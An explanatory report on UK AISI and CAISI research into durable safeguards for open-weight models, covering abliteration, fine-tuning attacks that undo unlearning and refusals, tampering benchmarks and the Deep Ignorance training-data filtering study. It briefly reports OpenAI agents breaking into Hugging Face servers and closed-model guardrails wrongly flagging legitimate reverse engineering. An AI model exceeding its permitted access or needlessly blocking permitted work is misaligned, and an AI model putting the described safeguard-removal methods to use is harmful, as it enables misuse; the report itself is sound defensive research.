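# Government AI safety institute research on durable safeguards for open-weight models

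## What is a durable safeguard, and why do government institutes study it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to a prompt. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model privately and alter it. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A safeguard on an open-weight model protects only to the extent that it survives users' changes. Researchers call a safeguard durable, or tamper-resistant, if it survives substantial changes to the model.

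Government institutes have joined the search for such safeguards. In a 2025 study, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI) worked with the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford to filter hazardous biology text out of a model's training data. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested what open-weight models can do.

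### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A large language model has billions of weights, and before training they are random. Training software shows the model a passage of text and compares its prediction of each next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that really follows. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

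new weights = old weights − (step size × slope of the error)

Developers repeat this training step over several stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text and computing, and it is where the model learns language and most of its factual knowledge. A shorter stage called annealing follows, with higher-quality and more specialised text. In post-training, the developer uses example conversations to train the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. All the stages update the same set of weights.

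Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. It takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the weights already hold most of what the model needs. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on a law firm's contracts is benign. Someone who fine-tunes the same model on answers to questions it is meant to refuse is tampering with it, using the same update rule the developer used. Tampering also includes directly editing the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt.

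### What survives a download

Most people use models that a company runs on its servers. Because the company keeps the weights and receives every prompt, it can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts, fix weaknesses, and withdraw the model. AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Copies can then circulate and run on private machines that nobody monitors.

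External content filters are the first safeguard to be lost when a model's weights are open. A developer can ship a filter alongside the model, but it is a separate program that users can choose not to run. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for companies that build products on an open model.

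Training builds refusals into a model's weights, so a user cannot just leave them out, but further training can remove them. A popular method called abliteration removes them without retraining. It finds the pattern of activations that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights so that the pattern no longer arises. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, Peter Garraghan of the AI-security firm Mindgard claimed that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search word "abliterated". Garraghan's firm sells defences, and many of the 8,000 may be variants of the same few originals. Even so, someone who wants a popular model without refusals can probably download one that someone else has already altered.

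Refusals are this easy to remove because the underlying knowledge is still in the weights, and the attacker only has to change when the model uses it. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to find the missing material, turn it into training text, and train the model until it can use it. This is why AISI ranks training-data curation among its two most important techniques for open-weight models. (The other is an audit in which the auditor has the weights and can try fine-tuning them for harm.) AISI says filtering in the EleutherAI study resisted adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training, whereas attackers can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of examples. However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) described the evidence for filtering as early and said it remained unclear how targeted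 and effective the technique can be in practice.

### Durability as a price

None of these methods gives a hard guarantee, as AISI says. An attacker with the weights, enough text and enough computing power could keep training the model until it learned whatever its developer left out. In the extreme case, the attacker could train a new model from scratch. Durability is therefore best understood as the amount of resources an attacker needs to restore the harmful ability.

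Researchers measure the effort needed to remove a safeguard in several ways. They may count training steps, which are updates to the model's weights, or the tokens the attacker processes in training. The number of tokens equals the number of steps times the tokens in each batch, so 1,000 steps on batches of 32,000 tokens use 32 million tokens. The number of distinct examples matters most where hazardous text is hard to find or write. Researchers can also measure the combined cost of data and hardware, but that figure goes out of date as computing gets cheaper.

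Expertise is the hardest to measure, so UK AISI approximates it by the time a skilled attacker needs. Its *Trends Report* gives an example from jailbreaks, which are attacks that work through the prompt and don't change the weights. AISI tested the biological-misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The first system's safeguards were broken in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak, while the second's took an expert more than seven hours and a new attack. Both were broken, but the second system was clearly better defended. By the same measure, safeguards on open-weight models were broken very quickly compared with those on well-defended closed models.

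The units used to measure durability don't convert easily into one another. A safeguard might withstand millions of tokens of loosely related text but fail against fifty well-chosen examples, so a durability figure means little without a description of the attack used to measure it.

The effort needed to remove a safeguard also protects less than it may seem to, because only one person has to remove it before copies of the altered model can spread. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the most skilled person willing to share the result, who may be far more skilled than the typical misuser. It also can't make attackers do more work than their next-best option requires. If they can easily download a comparable model without the safeguard, they will use that model instead.

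That next-best option keeps getting cheaper. AISI notes that the cost of developing a system of any fixed ability has historically fallen fast. Safeguards on the leading systems can therefore only delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes widely available. The delay is still useful. The *Trends Report* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

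### The British and American institutes

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it reports a technical staff of more than 100. In its first two years it studied over 30 frontier systems, the most capable of their time. AISI does research and has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or add a safeguard. Its early access to closed models depends on the companies, and lately also on the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK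 AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had answered a request for confirmation by publication.

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into CAISI on 3 June 2025. The centre stayed inside NIST, which described it as industry's primary contact in government for testing and collaborative research (NIST, 2025). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier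 AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) explained that CAISI tests closed models by agreement with their developers, who often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI cannot require developers to supply models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to draw up a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before other trusted partners get it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out reading this as a licensing or preclearance requirement. A bill introduced in November 2026 would make such reviews compulsory and require developers to submit their models to the National Security Agency.

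The American centre is also the less settled of the two. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law. By the autumn it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its earlier evaluations of open-weight models carry the name CAISI. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had begun giving the White House informal reports.

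An AI safety institute can download and test an open-weight model without anyone's consent, but it cannot recall the model afterwards, whatever the tests find. Governments could press developers to keep the riskiest models closed, which UK AISI lists among the strong defences. But open weights let users keep their data private and adapt a model to their own work, and some of UK AISI's own safety research needs them. According to CBS News, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, because the guardrails on closed models wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. More than 70 companies signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

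The British and American governments also have little power over the Chinese developers of several of the strongest open-weight models. Their institutes cannot order these developers to add a safeguard, but they can offer one that takes little money or effort to add and leaves the model as useful as before.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much time defenders have depends partly on how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. UK AISI first published an estimate of this lag in the *Trends Report*, putting it at four to eight months for general ability. Using other organisations' data, it measured the time between the release of each leading closed model and the first open model to equal or pass its score. The lag was four months on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It was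 at most eight months on the tests of METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task models can complete. AISI suggested that the two results may differ because developers who trail the leaders tune their models more heavily to popular benchmarks, or because open models have more trouble with long tasks.

The July 2026 cyber study used two kinds of tests developed by the institute. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. A technically minded novice could attempt the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second kind used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. The range that the study reports in detail involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take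 a human expert about 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times.

UK AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months. The 4-to-7-month estimate slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older and V4-Pro matched one five months older. On the 32-step cyber range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, but V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led the field in cyber ability. UK AISI considers the cyber range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to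 sustain a long plan.

The models' own safeguards did little to stop the testers. V4-Pro refused some tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers overcame these refusals by asking again a few times. Price was not a barrier either. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The gap could widen again. UK AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. That July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, which scored above GLM-5.2 but well below the frontier (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.2's successor,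 GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI uses a different index, so its figure does not show that the gap has grown since UK AISI measured it, but neither does it suggest that the gap is steadily narrowing.

UK AISI also warns against extending its cyber result to any other ability. This matters for durable safeguards because the EleutherAI study concerned biology, and neither of AISI's estimates measured the gap in hazardous biology. AISI has measured how much frontier models help novices in that field. Non-experts who used the models to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who had only the internet. The cyber figures are not a basis for estimating how soon an open-weight model would help novices as much.

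## How well do safeguards added after training survive?

Adding a safeguard to a finished model costs far less than training a new model without the hazardous text. But outside researchers have generally undone these added safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and sometimes in a single step.

### How the defences work

Refusal training is the simplest of them, and it leaves the model's knowledge in place.

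Unlearning goes after the knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set of text on the hazardous subject and a retain set of text the model should go on handling normally. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update on the forget set, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text:

new weights = old weights + (step size × slope of the error on the forget set)

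A model uses the same weights for many subjects, so this also damages unrelated abilities. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, which is called gradient difference.

Representation misdirection trains a model so that, when it reads hazardous text, its activations at a chosen layer move towards a fixed random pattern and the later layers receive noise. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that much of the effect comes from this noise rather than from removing knowledge. On that account, the altered model detects the hazardous subject and disrupts its own processing, so an attacker only has to stop the disruption.

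Circuit breaking trains small add-on sets of weights to keep the model's activations unchanged on the retain set and to make them orthogonal (at right angles) to the original activations on hazardous text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the EleutherAI filtering study, describes the aim as erasing everything about the harmful text that the activations encode linearly.

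In latent adversarial training, an optimiser searches for a change to the model's activations that brings the unwanted output back. The next update then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well even with that change in place. Developers can combine this method with circuit breaking or unlearning.

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated attacks on its weights. The training software fine-tunes a copy of the current model for harm, measures how much of the hazardous ability returns, and changes the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The defender has to run many of these small attacks during training, which takes a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate.

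### How quickly fine-tuning undid unlearning

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested these methods against a common set of attacks. The team included researchers from UK AISI, the University of Maryland and MIT. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights, and kept eight snapshots from each training run. They also included a TAR model that its developers had already published, for a total of 65 unlearned models. In addition, they tested nine ready-made variants of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them.

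Each model faced eleven attacks. Five used only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model itself. Of those six, two disturbed the activations, one deleted some of the weights, one fine-tuned the model on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it adversarially. For the unlearned models, the researchers measured the attacks' success on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless biology knowledge that stands in for knowledge useful in making bioweapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

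The table gives Che and colleagues' results for the original model and five of the defences. The last column shows scores on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers that also reflects fluency.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
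| Representation misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Misdirection with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking appeared to work almost perfectly when tested only with prompts, but tampering returned the model to within four points of the original model's untampered score. Models protected with the three methods not shown in the table scored between 64% and 71% after tampering.

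Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points against six of the eight methods.

TAR resisted much better, but its model struggled to write fluent text. To take account of such damage, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − chance)

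A score of 1 means that the model performs at chance on the hazardous subject and has lost no other ability. Circuit breaking lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 44 of a possible 45 points and general ability by about one point, so it scored 0.96. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 42 points but also reduced general ability by about 38 points, so it scored 0.09. Its durability therefore has little value for a developer who wants people to use the model.

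Tampering also defeated all of the refusal-trained models' safeguards. All of these results come from variants of one fairly small model, and Che and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently.

### Why tampering tests help with prompt attacks too

Tampering is a direct threat to open-weight models, and Che and colleagues argue that it is also a useful test for models whose weights stay private. Testers who search for harmful prompts can find only a lower limit on the worst a model can do, because someone else may find a prompt that produces worse behaviour. They can't try every prompt, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

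Engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect, and letting testers alter a model's weights is a similar overload test. If the model stays harmless even then, it probably lacks the harmful ability, and a clever prompt is unlikely to elicit it.

The stronger of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 unlearned models. UK AISI then supplied a harder test, a private prompt attack whose details the colleagues building the defences did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Because of the five exceptions, fine-tuning results give a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks can do, not a guaranteed upper limit.

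Tampering results also helped predict how badly a model would do against its worst prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

### What a recovered score proves

If an unlearned model's score rises after an attack, the knowledge may have remained in the weights, or the attack may have taught it to the model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the usual tests often cannot distinguish between the two. Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal of UK AISI co-wrote both this paper and the tampering study.

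In one experiment, the researchers generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors and fine-tuned a small model on some of them. The model predated the release of the invented authors, so it could not have known about them. Facts about one invented author reveal nothing about another, yet the model's score on the questions it had not seen rose significantly, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. In an unlearning test, the same effect would look like recovered knowledge.

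An attack prompt can also supply answers. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues found a 100-token string that, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Choosing among four answers takes 2 bits, so Feng and colleagues estimated that answering 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,430 bits (1,300 × 2 × 0.55). A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can hold roughly 1,500 bits.

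The calculation shows only that the answers could fit in an attack string, so the researchers tested whether this works in practice. They trained a copy of a small model on the test until it had memorised the answers, then used the copy to find an attack string. Placing the string before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so the gain could not have come from recovered knowledge.

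Scores also depend on how testers determine the model's answer. One common method takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. With an attack string added, an unlearned model scored 53.9% by this method but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Similarly, fine-tuning attacks tended to restore the original score when testers compared the probabilities of the letters, but not when they compared those of the full answers. In another experiment, one unlearning method seemed either to suppress knowledge or to make it easier to extract, depending on the format.

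Standard scores can also make a model appear to have forgotten information it still produces. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that had supposedly unlearned an invented author. Its standard scores for the old answer had dropped, with the answer's probability falling from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still mentioned English when asked which language the author wrote in.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and should cover the ways people will actually use the model. They recommend stating how much information an attack could have supplied and reporting results in several formats. They also suggest using memorisation tests, which look for the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a given text. If a very short prompt still produces a long passage from the forget set, unlearning has failed. If no such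 prompt is found, the model may still hold the knowledge in another form.

These criticisms matter less for open-weight safeguards than for claims that unlearning deletes knowledge, because an attacker can use the knowledge whether fine-tuning revives it or supplies it afresh, as long as doing so takes few resources. A more serious problem is that Che and colleagues relied on multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right letter may still be unable to explain a procedure.

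Re-teaching also cannot explain every recovery. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on general Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous biology, and the safeguard quickly stopped working. The model could hardly have learned the biology from that text, so the knowledge had almost certainly stayed in its weights. Someone adapting the model for an innocent purpose could also remove a safeguard this fragile by accident.

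### Why developers report more resistance than outsiders find

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), including four co-authors from UK AISI, reviewed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The most durable defence they knew of withstood around several hundred fine-tuning steps when people other than its developers attacked it.

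Some of the gap may arise because training steps vary in size. In the studies that O'Brien and colleagues compared, one step processed from 1 to 128 examples, so several hundred steps can mean several hundred examples or tens of thousands.

The figures also measure different things. When a defence's developers report 500 steps, they may have stopped testing there, and the defence might have lasted longer. An outside attacker's total can overstate how long a safeguard lasted, because some attackers keep training long after it has failed. O'Brien and colleagues found that the longest attacks in earlier studies of hazardous biology ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, so the step counts are a poor guide to which defence is stronger.

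A more serious problem is that defenders tend to test safeguards against attacks like the ones they trained against. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR and similar methods train against only a narrow class of tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, called it the first method that was robust to the attacks considered in the paper. That may well have been true, but real attackers are not limited to those attacks.

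Attackers also have a private copy of the weights, so they can keep trying to fine-tune away a safeguard for as long as time and money allow. Success can depend heavily on the training text and on technical choices such as the size of each update. A defender who tests a few combinations may miss the ones that work, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

Finally, a measure of resistance may not reflect damage to the model's other abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. TAR is the clearest example. O'Brien and colleagues cite both the Che study and a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues as evidence that TAR struggled to withstand fine-tuning and damaged the model. The Che study's own figures are much stronger evidence of the damage than of the difficulty withstanding fine-tuning.

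Even several hundred fine-tuning steps are a low barrier. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Newer benchmarks and defences

Researchers have begun to build standard tests that search for working attacks as a real attacker would. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and Tseng (2026) collected fine-tuning attacks, attacks on activations and published defences in one framework. They tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and tried a range of settings for every pairing of model and attack. They also measured whether the model stayed useful, so a defence could not score well merely by ruining the model.

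Hossain and colleagues tested defences that developers apply while training a model to behave safely, and these largely failed. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, fine-tuning a model to comply with jailbreak prompts. The result matters more than another successful attack on one method would, because they applied the same procedure to many models.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a similar tool to *TamperBench*, lets researchers test a model's safety both with its safeguards intact and under attack. It was built because public documents gave no sign that the leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing their models after removing the safeguards. Casper and colleagues discuss early versions of both tools and consider neither complete. Attackers can also merge two models, compress a model's weights or train a second model on the first one's outputs, and researchers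 have yet to test tamper-resistant defences properly against these methods.

Newer defences have not clearly proved more durable. Many are variations on the methods above, such as AntiDote, which uses another form of adversarial training. Others delete selected weights or try to teach the model false beliefs about dangerous procedures. Casper and colleagues report that nobody has yet thoroughly compared all these types of defence. They suggest training against a wider mix of attacks, or applying the defences earlier and for longer, but say that post-training methods may never deeply remove some knowledge. A May 2026 paper concludes, as its title states, that *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

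The 2026 survey *Unlearning in LLMs* concludes that most unlearning methods still involve trade-offs between practicality, completeness and robustness. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, another 2026 survey, adds that researchers still lack a common standard for judging these methods. Ideally, they would compare an unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten, but training a second model is too expensive for modern language models.

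### Why dangerous knowledge is hard to isolate

Even if unlearning were more durable, developers would still have to identify what to remove. Barez and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI and its Singaporean counterpart, argue that unlearning suits privacy better than safety. People can point to the personal records they want removed, but a dangerous ability seldom comes from a fixed set of documents.

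Their argument depends on the difference between knowledge and capability. Knowledge can be a single fact, whereas a capability comes from combining many facts and skills, most of them harmless. A model that has unlearned one chemical synthesis might work out another from general chemistry, and one that has unlearned a particular software exploit might rebuild it from basic programming. Such a model could pass every test on the forget set and still help with the dangerous task.

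The same knowledge can also be useful or harmful depending on who asks. A security team, for example, needs to know how an attack works to stop it. The company running a closed model can give verified professionals access that it denies to others. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same weights, so if the developer removes the knowledge, defenders lose it too.

Removing knowledge may even make the model less safe in other ways. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that fails to notice software vulnerabilities in new code because it no longer understands them. They also expect developers to need several attempts at defining what to remove, as people discover new routes to the same harm. This is a problem for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall earlier versions.

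Much of this is reasoning rather than measurement. For instance, Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that has unlearned weapons-related chemistry might find synthesis routes that are harder to detect, but they report no experiment that shows this. Their argument that harmless knowledge can combine into a harmful ability is more persuasive, and it applies equally to a model that never saw the hazardous text.

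## How did the EleutherAI and UK AISI study keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

If developers can't reliably make a finished model forget a subject, they can try leaving it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They removed biology text from a training dataset, trained models from scratch on the rest, and compared them with a model trained on the full dataset. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On one strict test of the unwanted biology, they scored at or barely above chance, but on another they scored clearly above it.

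### The idea and the team

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesized that an attacker would find it much harder to get harmful help from a model that had never learned the relevant facts. They expect this approach to work for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its training text. They don't expect it to work as well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with bad requests, because these don't depend on particular facts.

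Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. Kyle O'Brien, also of EleutherAI, led the filtering and pretraining, and Stephen Casper of UK AISI led the attacks and the experiments with rival defences. Seven of the ten authors listed UK AISI as an affiliation, and two of those seven also listed the University of Oxford. The person in charge of attacking the models therefore worked for a different organisation from the people who built them. This gives some protection against the weak testing that is common when inventors evaluate their own defences, though everyone involved was a co-author of the same paper.

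The team pretrained several models from scratch under a computing contract worth $476,000. EleutherAI developed the filters on processors donated by CoreWeave, a cloud company, and the team ran its tampering experiments on Isambard, a British research cluster.

The cost partly explains why nobody had published a similar study at this scale. O'Brien and colleagues add that AI companies can afford such experiments but have reasons to keep quiet about their training data, including competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Several companies had mentioned filtering harmful text without describing how they did it, how much they removed or what effect it had.

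The team chose biology because it is a commonly cited threat and because the WMDP-Bio benchmark came with a large set of labelled scientific papers. Since the benchmark covers only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, the team could be fairly open about its data and results.

### The keyword blocklist

The filter has two stages, and the first is a list of keywords. WMDP-Bio comes with 24,453 papers containing the stand-in knowledge, including those the test questions were based on, and 66,360 papers on general biology. The team used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing from papers in the first group. According to the paper's main text, the list came from all 24,453 papers, but the more detailed appendix gives the number as 15,231, the portion reserved for building the filters.

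Llama then checked whether each term on its own related to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the stand-in papers. This left 6,178 terms. Some are plainly relevant, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but others are everyday laboratory vocabulary, such as "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase".

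The filter flags any document that contains two or more listed terms. Searching for the terms requires only ordinary processors, which matters because there are 410 million pretraining documents to check.

In a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents with stand-in knowledge, but it also flagged many documents without any. Only 58% of the documents it flagged contained stand-in knowledge, and this share fell to 44% when the team added web pages labelled by Llama.

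### The classifier

The second stage is meant to recover some of the wrongly flagged documents. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 examples to sort text into two categories. About a third of the examples (67,517) contained the stand-in knowledge.

The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same facts might appear on the web in a lecture transcript or a set of exam questions. The team therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite each stand-in paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. The team also had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 flagged web documents, and added texts on subjects such as physics, law and cybersecurity as examples of what to keep.

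The ModernBERT classifier can read at most 8,192 tokens at once, so the software splits longer documents into chunks. The classifier gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain unwanted knowledge, and the software removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The team set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless text to letting unwanted text through.

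### Two filters, worked through

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions, the strong filter and the weak filter. Both use the blocklist alone on the pretraining data, removing 8.42% of documents (roughly 34.5 million), and they differ only in annealing.

The blocklist flags about 94 of every 1,000 annealing documents. The strong filter removes them all. The weak filter passes them to the classifier, which removes about 50 and returns the other 44 to the training data.

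O'Brien and colleagues think their filters probably have high false-positive rates, although a University of Oxford press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, credited the pipeline with removing "only the relevant materials". They printed a few randomly chosen documents that the weak filter had removed after both stages of checking. These included a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, a news story about oil prices and the Omicron variant, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The samples also included research on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, which is closer to the material the filter targets.

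Nobody knows the filters' error rate on the actual training data, because the team considered it too hard to label enough of that data to measure it. The only evidence that the filters caught most of the unwanted text is indirect and comes from the models trained on the remaining text, which did badly on the biology tests.

### What the filtering cost

Computing costs are usually counted in arithmetic operations. For these models, the team estimated the cost of training as:

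operations = 8.32 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training the 6.86-billion-weight model on 550 billion tokens took about 3.14 × 10²² operations. That is more than the usual 6 operations per weight per token, mainly because the software recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took about 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training total. The weak filter, which the team tested with the classifier used only in annealing, took 0.61%.

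Llama models labeling and rewriting documents accounted for about two-thirds of the filtering operations. A developer has to do that only once per subject, so the share could shrink for larger models.

Filtering looks less trivial when measured in hardware time. The full run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, nearly a fifth of the roughly 15,600 used to train one model. However, part of the filtering was keyword lookup that didn't need H100s, and several models can share one filtered dataset. A developer who wants to filter out another subject also needs labelled examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues got theirs ready-made from WMDP.

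### Models that differ only in their data

Every model has 6.9 billion weights and the same architecture as Pythia, an earlier EleutherAI model. The researchers trained each one on 500 billion tokens of English web text and then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Half of the annealing data was fresh web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and worked examples of tasks.

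The baseline model trained on all of this, unfiltered. To keep the comparison fair, the filtered models trained on their smaller datasets slightly more than once, so that they also reached 550 billion tokens. In the weak filter's annealing data, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the proportion of scientific text about the same, so a low biology score would be less likely to result from a general shortage of scientific text.

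All other training settings were identical, so O'Brien and colleagues could attribute differences between the models to the filtering. But they released only one model for each combination of filters, and two training runs can differ slightly by chance, so small differences between the models are weak evidence that the filtering had an effect.

The models are also weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the baseline got about half the WMDP-Bio questions right and spent the rest of its computing budget on filtering experiments. The baseline scored 52.8% on the full test, against 72.4% for the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The filters therefore had less knowledge to keep out than they would in a model that people actually use.

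### Making the biology test harder to game

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. When the team showed three larger models only the answer options, the models still got between 50% and 55% right.

A model that has learned no virology can still get questions right by picking the longest answer, which could hide the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test.

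The robust multiple-choice version leaves out the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, and keeps the other 868. The model with the weak filter answered 57% of the excluded questions correctly, but only 34% of the rest.

In the cloze version, the model never sees the four options together. The testers present the question with one possible answer at a time and calculate how probable the model finds that answer:

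answer score = sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens ÷ its length

The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by length stops short answers from winning because they contain fewer tokens. The model can't compare the options or rule any out, so this version depends more on knowing the answer. It has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the options, such as those with "Both A and D" as an answer.

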